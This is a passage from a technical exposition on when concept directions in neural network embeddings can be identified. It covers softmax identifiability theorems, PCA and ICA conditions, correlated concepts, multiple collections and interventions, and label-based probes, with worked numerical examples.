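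The proof is short. Mark everything in the second network with a prime. Since the probabilities agree, so does the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio, and taking logarithms gives

(w′_a − w′_b) · e′ = (w_a − w_b) · e.

Stacking this equation for d pairs of outputs gives L′ᵀe′ = Lᵀe, where the columns of L′ and L are the differences for each pair. The diversity condition ensures that both matrices have inverses, so e′ = Ae with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A depends only on the output weights, so it is the same for every input.

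K classes give at most K − 1 independent differences, so a classifier with d embedding coordinates needs at least d + 1 classes for the theorem to apply. ResNet50 has 2,048 embedding coordinates but only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the theorem does not cover it. Language models usually have far more tokens than embedding coordinates.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two networks to have embeddings of different sizes. They showed that two networks make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their embeddings that affect the output, with a matching map for the output weights. The rest of the embedding can differ in any way, including non-linearly. In ResNet50, the predictions depend on at most 999 dimensions of the embedding, which leaves at least 1,049 unconstrained. A concept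 stored in those dimensions could lie on a straight line in one network and on a curve in another without affecting any prediction.

Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear properties all language models with the same predictions must share. Suppose a model's embedding of any text followed by "Is the text written in English?" can be computed from its embedding of the text alone by one fixed linear function plus a constant. A linear classifier on the text's embedding can then reproduce the relative probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". If one model has this property, so does every other model with the same predictions, provided the relevant directions lie in the part of the embedding space that affects predictions. This would explain why separately trained models share a linear property, but not why any of them has it.

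Training may leave some concepts as directions because of regularities in the text. Within the part of the space that affects predictions, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest" if and only if the log-ratio of the first two words' probabilities is the same multiple of the log-ratio of the other two in every context. Some linear structure is therefore equivalent to a regularity in the model's predictions, which a good model would learn from human writing.

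Real networks meet the assumption of identical predictions only approximately. Marconato and colleagues also point out that a model using softmax cannot match the true distribution exactly, because softmax gives every text some probability and many sequences of tokens never occur. Roeder and colleagues tested how close the embeddings of trained networks come to being linearly related by looking for the linear maps that make two embeddings correlate most strongly. In a simulation with two-dimensional embeddings and 18 classes, the average correlation between two networks rose to its maximum during training. For networks trained on unlabelled image patches, it increased with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers,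 as we would expect from the theorem, which applies only to the layer just before the output. The theorem therefore does not support methods such as CRAFT when they move to earlier layers.

### From shared predictions to the true components

Two networks' embeddings could be related by a linear map even if both encode object size nonlinearly in the same way. A proof that e = Dz therefore has to relate the embedding to the components themselves, which requires assumptions about how the data were generated.

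Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, give conditions under which a classifier's embedding is a linear function of the component values z. They assume that z is a vector of length one, and so a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has its own point v_c on the sphere, and the class's examples scatter around it with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. There must be enough class points, sufficiently spread out. A continuous process turns z into an image, and different values of z always produce different images. The classifier has a continuous encoder with d coordinates and a linear output layer, which together must reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

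The earlier proof helps to explain why. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c as

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c · z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′ · z).

This is a softmax model with embedding z and output weights κv_c. A classifier with the lowest possible loss predicts the same probabilities, so comparing log-ratios shows that its embedding and z differ only by a linear map.

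The theorem's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the clusters. That assumption also conflicts with ICA's requirement that the components be independent. On a unit sphere the squares of the components add up to one, so knowing all but one of them determines the size of the last. The theorem therefore cannot justify the linearity assumption behind ICA's guarantee.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers and then used a linear decoder to predict the components from the embeddings. The decoder explained 99.8% of the variance with five components and 100 classes, but only 82.1% with twenty components and 65.5% with five components in very tight clusters. Practical training can therefore fall well short of the theoretical optimum. When the clusters violated the assumptions, the decoder still explained 99.6% of the variance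 if they were normally distributed and 85.4% if they were Laplace-distributed.

They also trained a ResNet18 network to classify the objects in several collections of images with known components. In Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with a single object in a room, the correlation between the decoded and true values was 0.99 for object size and 0.93 for orientation. Decoding from the raw pixels gave 0.21 and 0.04. In real photographs of a robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71.

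The theorem does not cover these results, because it would require 513 classes for 512 coordinates, and the network distinguishes only a few shapes. Something other than the theorem's mechanism must contribute, perhaps the convolutional architecture. The comparison with raw pixels cannot separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. For ImageNet photographs, Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks. Most human-annotated properties were easier to decode after training, but a linear decoder could already detect some, such as unusual darkness or brightness, in an untrained network or in the pixels.

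### Predictions do not fix angles

Even where these theorems apply, they usually determine the embedding only up to an invertible linear map. Let the columns of W be the output vectors, so that the logits are Wᵀe. Replace every embedding e by Ae and W by A⁻ᵀW, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logits are

(A⁻ᵀW)ᵀ(Ae) = WᵀA⁻¹Ae = Wᵀe,

so every softmax prediction stays the same.

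The angles between concepts do change. Suppose two components have the encoding directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

A = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]].

In the transformed network, the two components have encoding directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the angle between them has shrunk from 90 to 53 degrees. The embedding (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 0.8), and the class weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.5). The logit is still 3 (2 + 1 before, 2.6 + 0.4 now). The components also still contribute 2 and 1, as long as we use their new directions.

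We therefore cannot use a network's predictions to confirm that the cosine similarity of two concept directions means anything. K-means relies on distances and PCA on perpendicular encoding directions, so both may return different concepts for two networks that behave identically. ICA's guarantee holds for any invertible D, so it does not have this problem.

Other aspects of a network can narrow the choice of A. For example, a ReLU before the final layer rules out every linear map that would give an embedding negative entries. Reizinger and colleagues also studied a training method in which every image is its own class. They considered the case where output vectors must have length one, a constraint that ordinary classifiers don't have. They proved that the embedding then equals the true components up to a rotation or reflection and a common scale, which preserves angles.

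Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) take a different approach in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They replace the ordinary inner product with one chosen to suit the concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if a writer can change either one without changing the other, as with the language of a word and its grammatical gender. Park, Choe and Veitch want such concepts to be perpendicular. Under the further assumption that separable concepts vary independently across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, they arrive at

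⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where u and v are concept directions in the space of output vectors, and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors over the vocabulary. Transforming the network replaces u by A⁻ᵀu, v by A⁻ᵀv and C⁻¹ by AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The factors cancel, so networks with the same predictions have the same angles under this inner product. In LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023, most pairs of separable concepts came out nearly perpendicular.

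The same matrix also converts reading directions into encoding directions. If the example has four classes with original weights (±1, ±1), C is the identity matrix before the transformation, and C⁻¹ = AAᵀ after it. Multiplying the second component's reading direction, (0, 1.25), by AAᵀ gives its encoding direction, (0.6, 0.8).

But choosing an inner product is not enough to identify the concept directions. With six components, assumptions have to determine 30 numbers, and requiring the directions to be perpendicular determines only 15 of them. The other 15 specify a rotation in six dimensions, which an analyst would still have to find by other means.

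### Concepts on circles

Some concepts do not fit on a single line at all. On a line, the days of the week would have to start somewhere, and Sunday would end up six steps from Monday. A circle keeps all neighbouring days equally close. It needs two coordinates, for example

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), with k = 0 for Monday up to k = 6 for Sunday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found such circles in language models. They grouped sparse autoencoder atoms that point in similar directions and plotted the embeddings that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year appeared in order around a circle. When they changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the answers changed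 accordingly, which shows that they depend on the circle. The researchers count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it cannot be split into parts that are independent or never occur together, which excludes planes that merely combine two simpler concepts.

A circle fits e = Dz if we count the cosine and the sine as two components. The premise then holds, but neither component corresponds to anything a person would name. The cosine, for example, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Rotating the axes gives another pair of coordinates that describes the days equally well. If the embeddings are spread evenly around the circle, rotation also leaves their distribution unchanged, so methods that rely on the distribution of the scores can identify the plane but not the axes within it.

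An object's orientation poses a similar problem. Reizinger and colleagues left periodic components out of their tests because a network may store them on a curved surface. They also note that an object's possible rotations in space form a different kind of surface from the sphere in their theorem. Good recovery of size and position is therefore little evidence of how well rotation through a full circle can be recovered.

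### Measuring linearity in rendered scenes

Leemann and colleagues examined the premise on Shapes3D, where they could change one component of a scene while holding the other five fixed. They encoded the altered images, recorded how the embedding moved, and took the direction in which these movements varied most as the component's encoding direction. The six directions form an estimate of D. The inverse of this estimate is what they call the linear entanglement matrix, which shows how much each component changes with a step along each embedding coordinate.

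In one autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, they observed "almost perfect" linearity. Each of the six components had a direction, though some of the directions were not perpendicular. This is encouraging partly because the theorems above do not apply to autoencoders, which make no softmax predictions. But the procedure always returns a main direction, even for a curved path, and it starts from a single scene. A stricter test would report how much of the movement each direction leaves unexplained and repeat the measurement from other scenes.

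Leemann and colleagues got a less favourable result with a different autoencoder, which they had trained on scenes where floor and wall colour were strongly correlated. Their disjoint mechanism analysis separated the two colours fairly well, but no method they tried separated shape from size. They say this failure is "most likely" due to non-linear encoding, which they did not measure.

Shape is an awkward component for a linear model. Shapes3D contains cubes, cylinders, spheres and capsules, which have no natural order. If one number represents shape, e = Dz requires the four shapes to lie along a line, spaced according to the arbitrary numbers assigned to them. Four categories can take up three dimensions, but an embedding with one coordinate per component has only one dimension left for shape if the other five components each occupy one.

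### What a concept's direction can still mean

When e = Dz fails, a concept may still have a reading direction but no single encoding direction. Suppose an embedding stores one component t as (t, t²). The reading direction (1, 0) recovers t exactly for every input. As t increases, the embedding moves in the direction (1, 2t), which turns by 63 degrees between t = 0 and t = 1. An analyst could measure the concept with one fixed vector, but adding a fixed vector to increase it would soon move the embedding off the curve, to points that no input produces.

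The example also shows that exact linear decoding of every component does not guarantee that the embedding is linear in the components. If an embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are components, and a reading direction returns each component exactly, then inverting the matrix of reading directions gives e = Dz. But if the embedding has more coordinates than components, as in the 512-dimensional embeddings of Reizinger and colleagues, every component can have an exact reading direction while the embedding curves in the remaining dimensions.

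If the encoder is smooth, a curved concept still has an encoding direction at each input, given by the derivative of the embedding with respect to the component. In this sense, the premise can hold in one region of the embedding space. For example, a direction estimated from photographs taken at night may describe how darkness affects other night scenes but be wrong for photographs taken at noon.

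For the days of the week, the local direction is the tangent to the circle, and the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday. The plane that contains the circle is the same for every day, so it is a better candidate for a discovery method to recover. A category such as shape can have one reading direction per value, for example one that separates cubes from everything else. In both cases the number of directions differs from the number of concepts, and the criterion Me = PSz applies only after someone has decided which quantities to count as components.

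## Theorems that rely on how concepts vary across the data

The linear model e = Dz does not determine D, because any invertible matrix turns one factorisation of the embeddings into another. Assumptions about how the components vary across inputs can narrow the choice, for instance that the floor colour of a scene is independent of the size of the object in it. Independence alone is not enough when the components have a Gaussian distribution, or when the encoder can apply arbitrary nonlinear transformations to them.

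### Gaussian components have no preferred axes

Let the components be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the distribution looks the same from every angle. Take any rotation R and define z′ = Rz and D′ = DRᵀ. The new components are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, and

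D′z′ = DRᵀRz = Dz,

so they produce exactly the same embeddings. No method can tell z from z′, however many embeddings it receives.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains this by counting. The mean and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution. With six components, the covariance matrix of the embeddings has 21 distinct entries, while D has 36. The missing 15 numbers are the ones needed to specify a rotation in six dimensions.

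This case is common in practice. Leemann and colleagues point out that popular generative models, such as variational autoencoders, often work with Gaussian embeddings.

### Non-linear mixtures

If an unknown non-linear function mixes the components, independence is not enough to identify them, whatever their distribution. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; fuller version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted.

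The basic construction goes back to Darmois in 1952. Suppose we measure the brightness and size of the objects in a set of images, and the two are related. We then replace each size by its rank among the images with the same brightness, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The ranks are spread evenly over this range at every brightness, so brightness and rank are independent components that together reproduce the data. We could equally have started with brightness plus size, or any other mixture, and constructed a second variable independent of it in the same way. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the components. We can also stretch each variable to give it any continuous distribution, so assuming a non-Gaussian distribution does not help.

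Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any independent components with a continuous distribution, they construct infinitely many one-to-one maps that leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every original component. The construction converts each component to a Gaussian variable, rotates the result, and converts it back.

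For example, two independent components that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.5 and 0.9 at one data point. The corresponding points of the standard normal distribution are 0 and 1.28. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the first component rises to 0.6, both new coordinates change, to 0.86 and 0.77. Across the data, the new coordinates are also independent and uniform.

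An algorithm that receives only the images cannot determine which pair generated them. If its output matches the original components, it does not match the mixed components of a second generative process that produces the same images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true with unlimited data. However, the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

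Post-hoc discovery avoids these results only because it assumes e = Dz, which excludes curved maps. If a network stores size along a curve, we cannot use the independence of the components to work out how to straighten it.

### Uncorrelated components with unequal variances

PCA finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores. Leemann and colleagues state that it recovers every component, up to order and sign, when the components are uncorrelated, their variances are non-zero and all different, and D is orthonormal, meaning that the encoding directions are perpendicular and have length one.

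Leemann and colleagues give a short proof. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the components' variances, and let M be the orthonormal matrix that PCA returns. The scores are Me = MDz = Qz, where Q = MD is orthonormal because M and D are. The scores are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix

QΛQᵀ = Γ

is diagonal. Multiplying by Qᵀ on the left gives ΛQᵀ = QᵀΓ, which means that each row of Q is an eigenvector of Λ. A diagonal matrix whose entries all differ has only the coordinate axes as eigenvectors. Each row of Q therefore contains a single 1 or −1 and otherwise zeros, so each score equals one component, possibly with its sign flipped.

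The theorem permits Gaussian components. An orthonormal D in six dimensions has 15 free numbers and the variances add six, for a total of 21, which is also the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. The theorem assumes that the encoding directions are perpendicular, which nobody can verify from the network's predictions.

If two components have equal variances, every rotation within their plane leaves the scores uncorrelated. If the variances are nearly equal, a small sampling error can turn PCA's axes by a large angle. Suppose the true variances are 1.02 and 1. In a sample of 10,000 embeddings, two uncorrelated components typically have a covariance of about 0.01 by chance. The angle θ by which PCA's axes turn satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/(1.02 − 1) = 1, so the axes turn by 22.5 degrees.

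### Independent components that are not Gaussian

ICA does not require perpendicular directions but makes a stronger assumption about the components. As Leemann and colleagues state the theorem, the components must be independent and have non-zero variances, and at most one may be Gaussian. D can then be any invertible matrix. If a matrix M produces independent scores, they are the true components up to order and scale.

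Hyvärinen and colleagues give a proof that uses the same eigenvector argument. First rescale the components to variance 1 and whiten the embeddings, which means transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and also have variance 1. Any candidate scores y that are independent with variance 1 then equal Qz for some orthonormal Q. Since the components are independent, the log-density of y is a sum of one term per component:

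log p(y) = Σ log pᵢ(qᵢ · y),

where qᵢ is column i of Q and pᵢ is the density of component i. If the entries of y are independent too, log p(y) is also a sum of functions of single entries, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. In matrix form,

QHQᵀ is diagonal,

where H is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the second derivatives of log pᵢ at zᵢ. This is the equation from the PCA proof with H in place of Λ.

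The second derivative of the log-density is −1 everywhere for a Gaussian with variance 1, but varies for any other smooth density. If at most one component is Gaussian, we can therefore choose an input at which all entries of H differ, and conclude that Q only reorders the components and flips signs. If two components are Gaussian, their entries are both −1 at every input, so a rotation in their plane remains undetermined, but the other components are still identifiable. This proof needs smooth densities, but Leemann and colleagues rely on a more general theorem by Comon (1994) that also covers, for example, uniform components.

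A calculation with uniform components shows what an algorithm can measure. The excess kurtosis of a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If y = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ is a rotated mixture of two independent components with excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, its own excess kurtosis is

κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

For two uniform components, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 at 0 degrees, −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees. The variance and correlation of the scores are the same at every angle. ICA can find the true axes by rotating the whitened embeddings until the excess kurtosis is as far from 0 as possible. With Gaussian components, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it can't be used to find the axes.

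The theorem describes what is possible with unlimited data. With 10,000 embeddings, the measured excess kurtosis of a Gaussian variable typically differs from 0 by about 0.05. Components with an excess kurtosis of −0.05 satisfy the theorem's conditions, but an algorithm that relies on kurtosis could hardly distinguish their axes from any others.

### Correlated concepts

Both theorems exclude correlated concepts, which are common. Leemann and colleagues mention height and weight, and the dark backgrounds of jack-o'-lantern pictures.

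Take two components with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and suppose the encoder stores each on its own coordinate, which is the easiest possible case. The covariance matrix is

[[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

When two concepts have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, their covariance matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. PCA therefore returns the sum and the difference of the two concepts. The sum correlates 0.95 with each concept, so an analyst looking at the highest-scoring images would probably see both and might take them for a single concept. Weakening the correlation to 0.1 does not help, because the eigenvectors stay the same and only the variances change, to 1.1 and 0.9. The error is smaller when the concepts have unequal variances. If the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 turns the axes by 23 degrees rather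 than 45.

ICA has the same difficulty because its scores are always uncorrelated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated scores can have an average correlation of at most 0.89 with the concepts they match. At that maximum, each score also has a correlation of 0.45 with the other concept.

An analyst could test whether ICA's scores really are independent. If they are not, the theorem does not apply. But a successful test does not show that they are the concepts. Suppose that a bird's wingspan depends on its body size:

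wingspan = 0.8 × body size + u,

where u is independent of body size, neither is Gaussian, and body size and wingspan have variance 1. The embedding is then

e = d₁ × body size + d₂ × wingspan = (d₁ + 0.8d₂) × body size + d₂ × u,

where d₁ and d₂ are the encoding directions of body size and wingspan. ICA returns body size and u, which are perfectly independent. The score u measures how long the wings are relative to the body, and the encoding direction for body size includes the growth in wingspan that normally comes with it.

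Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when variables influence each other linearly and without cycles, ICA recovers the independent disturbances, which are body size and u in this example. If we have measured the variables, we can then match each disturbance to its variable and work out which variables influence which others. We can't do this in concept discovery because the variables are the unknown concepts.

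### Collections with different variances

Two collections of inputs can determine D even if the components are Gaussian. Suppose the components are uncorrelated in both, with the variances in the diagonal matrices Λ_A and Λ_B. The encoder is the same, so D is too, as long as the linear model holds for both collections. The covariance matrices of the embeddings are

C_A = DΛ_ADᵀ and C_B = DΛ_BDᵀ.

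Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first removes Dᵀ:

C_BC_A⁻¹ = D(Λ_BΛ_A⁻¹)D⁻¹.

The columns of D are therefore the eigenvectors of C_BC_A⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the variances. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale. The procedure is called joint diagonalisation because D⁻¹ makes both covariance matrices diagonal.

Take the earlier example D = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]], with brightness as component 1 and object size as component 2. In studio photographs both have variance 1. In outdoor photographs brightness has variance 4, while size still has variance 1. This gives

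C_A = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], C_B = [[4.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]],

C_BC_A⁻¹ = [[4, −2.25], [0, 1]].

The eigenvector for eigenvalue 4 is (1, 0), and the one for eigenvalue 1 is proportional to (0.6, 0.8). These are the two encoding directions, even though they are not perpendicular. If moving outdoors had doubled both variances, C_BC_A⁻¹ would be twice the identity matrix, and every vector would be an eigenvector.

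The method still needs uncorrelated components. If brightness and size had a correlation of 0.8 in both collections, the method would return d₁ + 0.32d₂ and d₁ + 1.55d₂ instead of d₁ and d₂. An analyst with only two collections could not detect this error, because any two covariance matrices of full rank have a joint diagonalisation. With a third collection, the analyst can check whether the same D diagonalises all three matrices.

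Signal-processing researchers, among them Pham and Cardoso (2001), developed this idea for signals whose variance changes over time. The covariance between the embeddings of consecutive video frames also has the form DΛDᵀ if each component is correlated with its own past but not with the past of the others. We can use this covariance in place of C_B if the components change at different speeds. Leemann and colleagues apply the same algebra to gradients instead of embeddings.

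Differences between collections can even overcome the impossibility results for non-linear mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data that come in known segments, with components whose distributions change from one segment to the next. They assume that the log-density of component sᵢ in segment τ is

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ),

where only the number λ_τᵢ depends on the segment. The log-density of an input is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. Subtracting the log-density of the same input in segment 0 removes both bᵢ and the stretching term, since neither depends on the segment. What remains is a linear function of the values qᵢ(sᵢ). With more segments than components and enough variation between them, two models that fit the data can differ only by a linear map of these values, and ordinary ICA then fixes the map.

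Any observed variable that changes the distributions, such as the country in an international study, can replace the segment number. The result identifies each component only up to a function of that component alone. If each component is Gaussian with mean 0 and only its variance changes, qᵢ(sᵢ) is the square of sᵢ, so the sign is lost and unusually dark images cannot be distinguished from unusually bright ones.

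### Filtered collections and interventions

All of these results still assume independent or uncorrelated components. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) avoids any assumption about how the concepts are distributed by supplementing a base collection with collections filtered for particular concepts. For example, the base collection might contain images of all kinds of objects, and an added collection might contain only images of dark red ones.

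In their model, a concept is a vector a whose inner product with the hidden representation z gives the concept's value, so it is a reading direction. The person filtering judges this value with a Gaussian error of variance σ² and keeps inputs whose judged value is b. If p(z) is the density of the base collection, the density of the filtered one is proportional to

p(z) exp(−(b − a · z)² / 2σ²).

Dividing by p(z) leaves only the exponential factor, so the log-ratio of the two densities is a quadratic function of the concept value. This holds for any p, including when the concepts are Gaussian or strongly correlated.

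If we already have a linear embedding, one collection filtered for one concept is enough to find that concept's reading direction, because the log-ratio changes only along that direction. Rajendran and colleagues solve a harder problem, in which the map from z to the input is unknown and non-linear, and we aren't told which concepts each collection was filtered for. To identify n concepts, they need the base collection and at least n + 1 filtered ones. For any two concepts, some collection must be filtered for the first but not the second, and the filter values must vary enough. Identifying five concepts therefore typically takes seven collections, even if z has 1,000 dimensions, whereas most methods that reconstruct all of z would need about 1,000 collections.

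On synthetic data with a non-linear mixture, the recovered values were matched one to one with the true values. The average correlation between them, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), was 0.96 for two concepts in a three-dimensional representation and 0.87 for four concepts in eight dimensions.

The assumption about the filter is easy to violate. A person selecting dark photographs may be more willing to call a photograph dark if it contains a jack-o'-lantern. The selection then depends on both concepts, and the direction we recover is a mixture of the two.

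Filtering is also different from intervening. Selecting dark photographs from a collection raises the share of jack-o'-lanterns, while darkening the photographs ourselves does not. In the linear model, an intervention that changes only component k by an amount t moves each embedding by exactly td_k. One pair of inputs, before and after the intervention, therefore reveals one column of D without any assumption about the distribution. But the intervention can be hard to carry out. Rendering software can change only the floor colour of a scene, but few people could edit a photograph of a bird to change only its wingspan.

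### Pairs that differ in one or several concepts

When researchers cannot make such precise changes, they often average over many approximate pairs. Inference-time intervention, for example, makes a language model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions.

Rajendran and colleagues argue that this average is a good choice because all differences unrelated to truth cancel out if the pairs are diverse enough. They conclude that the average is parallel to the concept vector a. But a is a reading direction, and averaging pairs gives an encoding direction, so their conclusion holds only if the two directions coincide. The average is still the right vector to add to change a concept, because that requires the concept's encoding direction.

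In their test on LLaMA, a 2023 language model, intervening with the average difference raised the share of correct answers on a truthfulness benchmark from 25.7% to 28.8%, while intervening with the weights of a classifier raised it to 27.0%. This fits the distinction, although the two interventions also differed in strength.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, show that the pairs can differ in several unknown concepts at once. Their example is a pair of product descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three attributes and share two. The difference between the two embeddings contains only the encoding directions of what has changed:

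e′ − e = D(z′ − z).

Only the concepts that vary within pairs need linearly independent encoding directions, so the total number of concepts can exceed the number of embedding coordinates. Researchers can therefore study a few concepts in a network that encodes many more.

Suppose there are three such concepts and every pair differs in exactly two of them. The differences from pairs that change concepts 1 and 2 fill the plane spanned by d₁ and d₂, and those from pairs that change concepts 2 and 3 fill the plane spanned by d₂ and d₃. These planes meet in a line along d₂. The differences from pairs that change concepts 1 and 3 fill a third plane, which meets the first along d₁ and the second along d₃. All three directions can therefore be identified, even though no pair isolates a single concept.

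The general condition is that for every concept k, every other concept must change in some of the pairs where k stays the same. If two concepts always change together, their directions cannot be separated. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, but the concepts may be correlated.

Joshi and colleagues find the directions with an autoencoder that rebuilds the differences while keeping the average number of non-zero scores no higher than the true average number of changed concepts. They first prove that perfect reconstruction determines the scores up to an invertible matrix. They then use an earlier result by Lachapelle and colleagues that, under the condition on the pairs, any such matrix that does more than reorder and rescale the concepts raises the average number of non-zero scores.

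The guarantee requires knowing how many concepts vary and how many change on average. It also applies to the exact count of non-zero scores, which the researchers replace with the L1 norm in practice. In their experiments on language models, they used as many scores as embedding coordinates. In a separate test, recovery dropped substantially when the autoencoder had more scores than there were varying concepts. They suggest forming pairs by drawing two texts at random, but random texts of any length probably differ in almost every concept, and the condition fails if every concept changes in every pair.

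Using embeddings from the 2024 language model Gemma-2-2B, they compared the method with standard sparse autoencoders and with a linear probe, a classifier trained on concept labels. They again used the MCC as the measure, this time with the labels as the true values.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope, a pre-trained sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs that differ only in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
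| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for the correlated concepts, where the theorem implies it should be largest, and small on the two natural data sets. For refusal, labels were far more useful than differences between pairs.

### What labels add

Labels appear to solve the problem, since they tell us which concept we are looking for. But they do not by themselves separate it from concepts that tend to occur with it. Suppose concept 1 is present in half of the inputs. Concept 2 is present in 90% of the inputs with concept 1 and in 10% of those without it. An analyst with labels for concept 1 subtracts the mean embedding without the concept from the mean embedding with it. The average change in concept 1 is 1, and the average change in concept 2 is 0.9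 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the result is

d₁ + 0.8d₂.

If the two encoding directions are perpendicular and equally long, this vector points 39 degrees away from d₁. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

If we have labels for both concepts, we can avoid the bias in the difference of means by using regression to predict the embedding from the two labels together. The coefficients are then d₁ and d₂, because each one measures the effect of its concept with the other held fixed. Predicting the embedding from the first label alone gives the biased difference of means again.

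We can also predict the label of concept 1 from the embedding, as a linear probe does. In the exact model e = Dz this gives the correct reading direction, even without labels for concept 2, because the reading direction predicts the label without error. With d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the procedures return:

| Procedure | Labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Concept 1 | (1.48, 0.64), which is d₁ + 0.8d₂ |
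| Predict the embedding from both labels | Concepts 1 and 2 | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoding directions |
| Predict label 1 from the embedding | Concept 1 | (1, −0.75), the reading direction of concept 1 |

The probe loses this advantage when the embedding also contains noise. Suppose each concept has its own coordinate, with added noise that has a fifth of the concept's variance. The best linear prediction of concept 1 then gives a weight of 0.7 to its own coordinate and 0.2 to the coordinate of concept 2. When the noise variance equals the concept's variance, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24. Because the two concepts usually occur together, the coordinate of concept 2 gives extra evidence about concept 1, and a probe trained to predict the label will use it. High accuracy does not rule this out, since a score based only on concept 2 would still agree with the label of concept 1 in 90%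 of inputs.

Even without noise, a correct reading direction for one concept is not enough to find its encoding direction. Measuring how the embedding varies with the concept's score again yields a multiple of d₁ + 0.8d₂. To separate d₁ from d₂, we need the scores or labels of both concepts.

If another concept correlates with these two and affects the embedding but nobody has labelled it, the regression on the two labels assigns part of its effect to them. For example, an analyst who labels jack-o'-lanterns and darkness but overlooks the orange glow will get a jack-o'-lantern direction that contains some of the glow direction. Choosing or weighting the inputs so that concept 2 is equally common with and without concept 1 removes the term 0.8d₂ from the difference of means, but this too works only for concepts that someone has thought of.

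*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) first finds the variables using a method with an identifiability guarantee, then uses a small number of labels just to match each variable to a named concept. If the relationship between variables and concepts is linear, the matching has a guarantee for a finite number of labels. A more flexible version has a guarantee that holds as the number of labels grows. This approach requires fewer labels because they do not have to separate the concepts, but a one-to-one matching cannot separate two concepts that are already mixed in one variable.

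## Theorems that rely on how concepts affect the input

PCA and ICA cannot separate concepts that tend to occur together, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. Leemann and colleagues avoid this limitation by making assumptions about how each concept changes an image, rather than how its values vary across a collection of images. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns may be dark, but dimming the lights still changes a photograph differently from adding a jack-o'-lantern. These assumptions allow the concepts' values to be correlated and to follow any distribution, including a Gaussian one.

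### Disjoint and orthogonal effects

The generator g turns K component values into an image with L pixel values. Its Jacobian J_g has L rows and K columns. Column k shows how fast each pixel changes when component k increases and the others stay fixed. We call this column the effect of component k.

Leemann and colleagues study two conditions on the effects. A generator has disjoint mechanisms if no pixel responds to more than one component, so that

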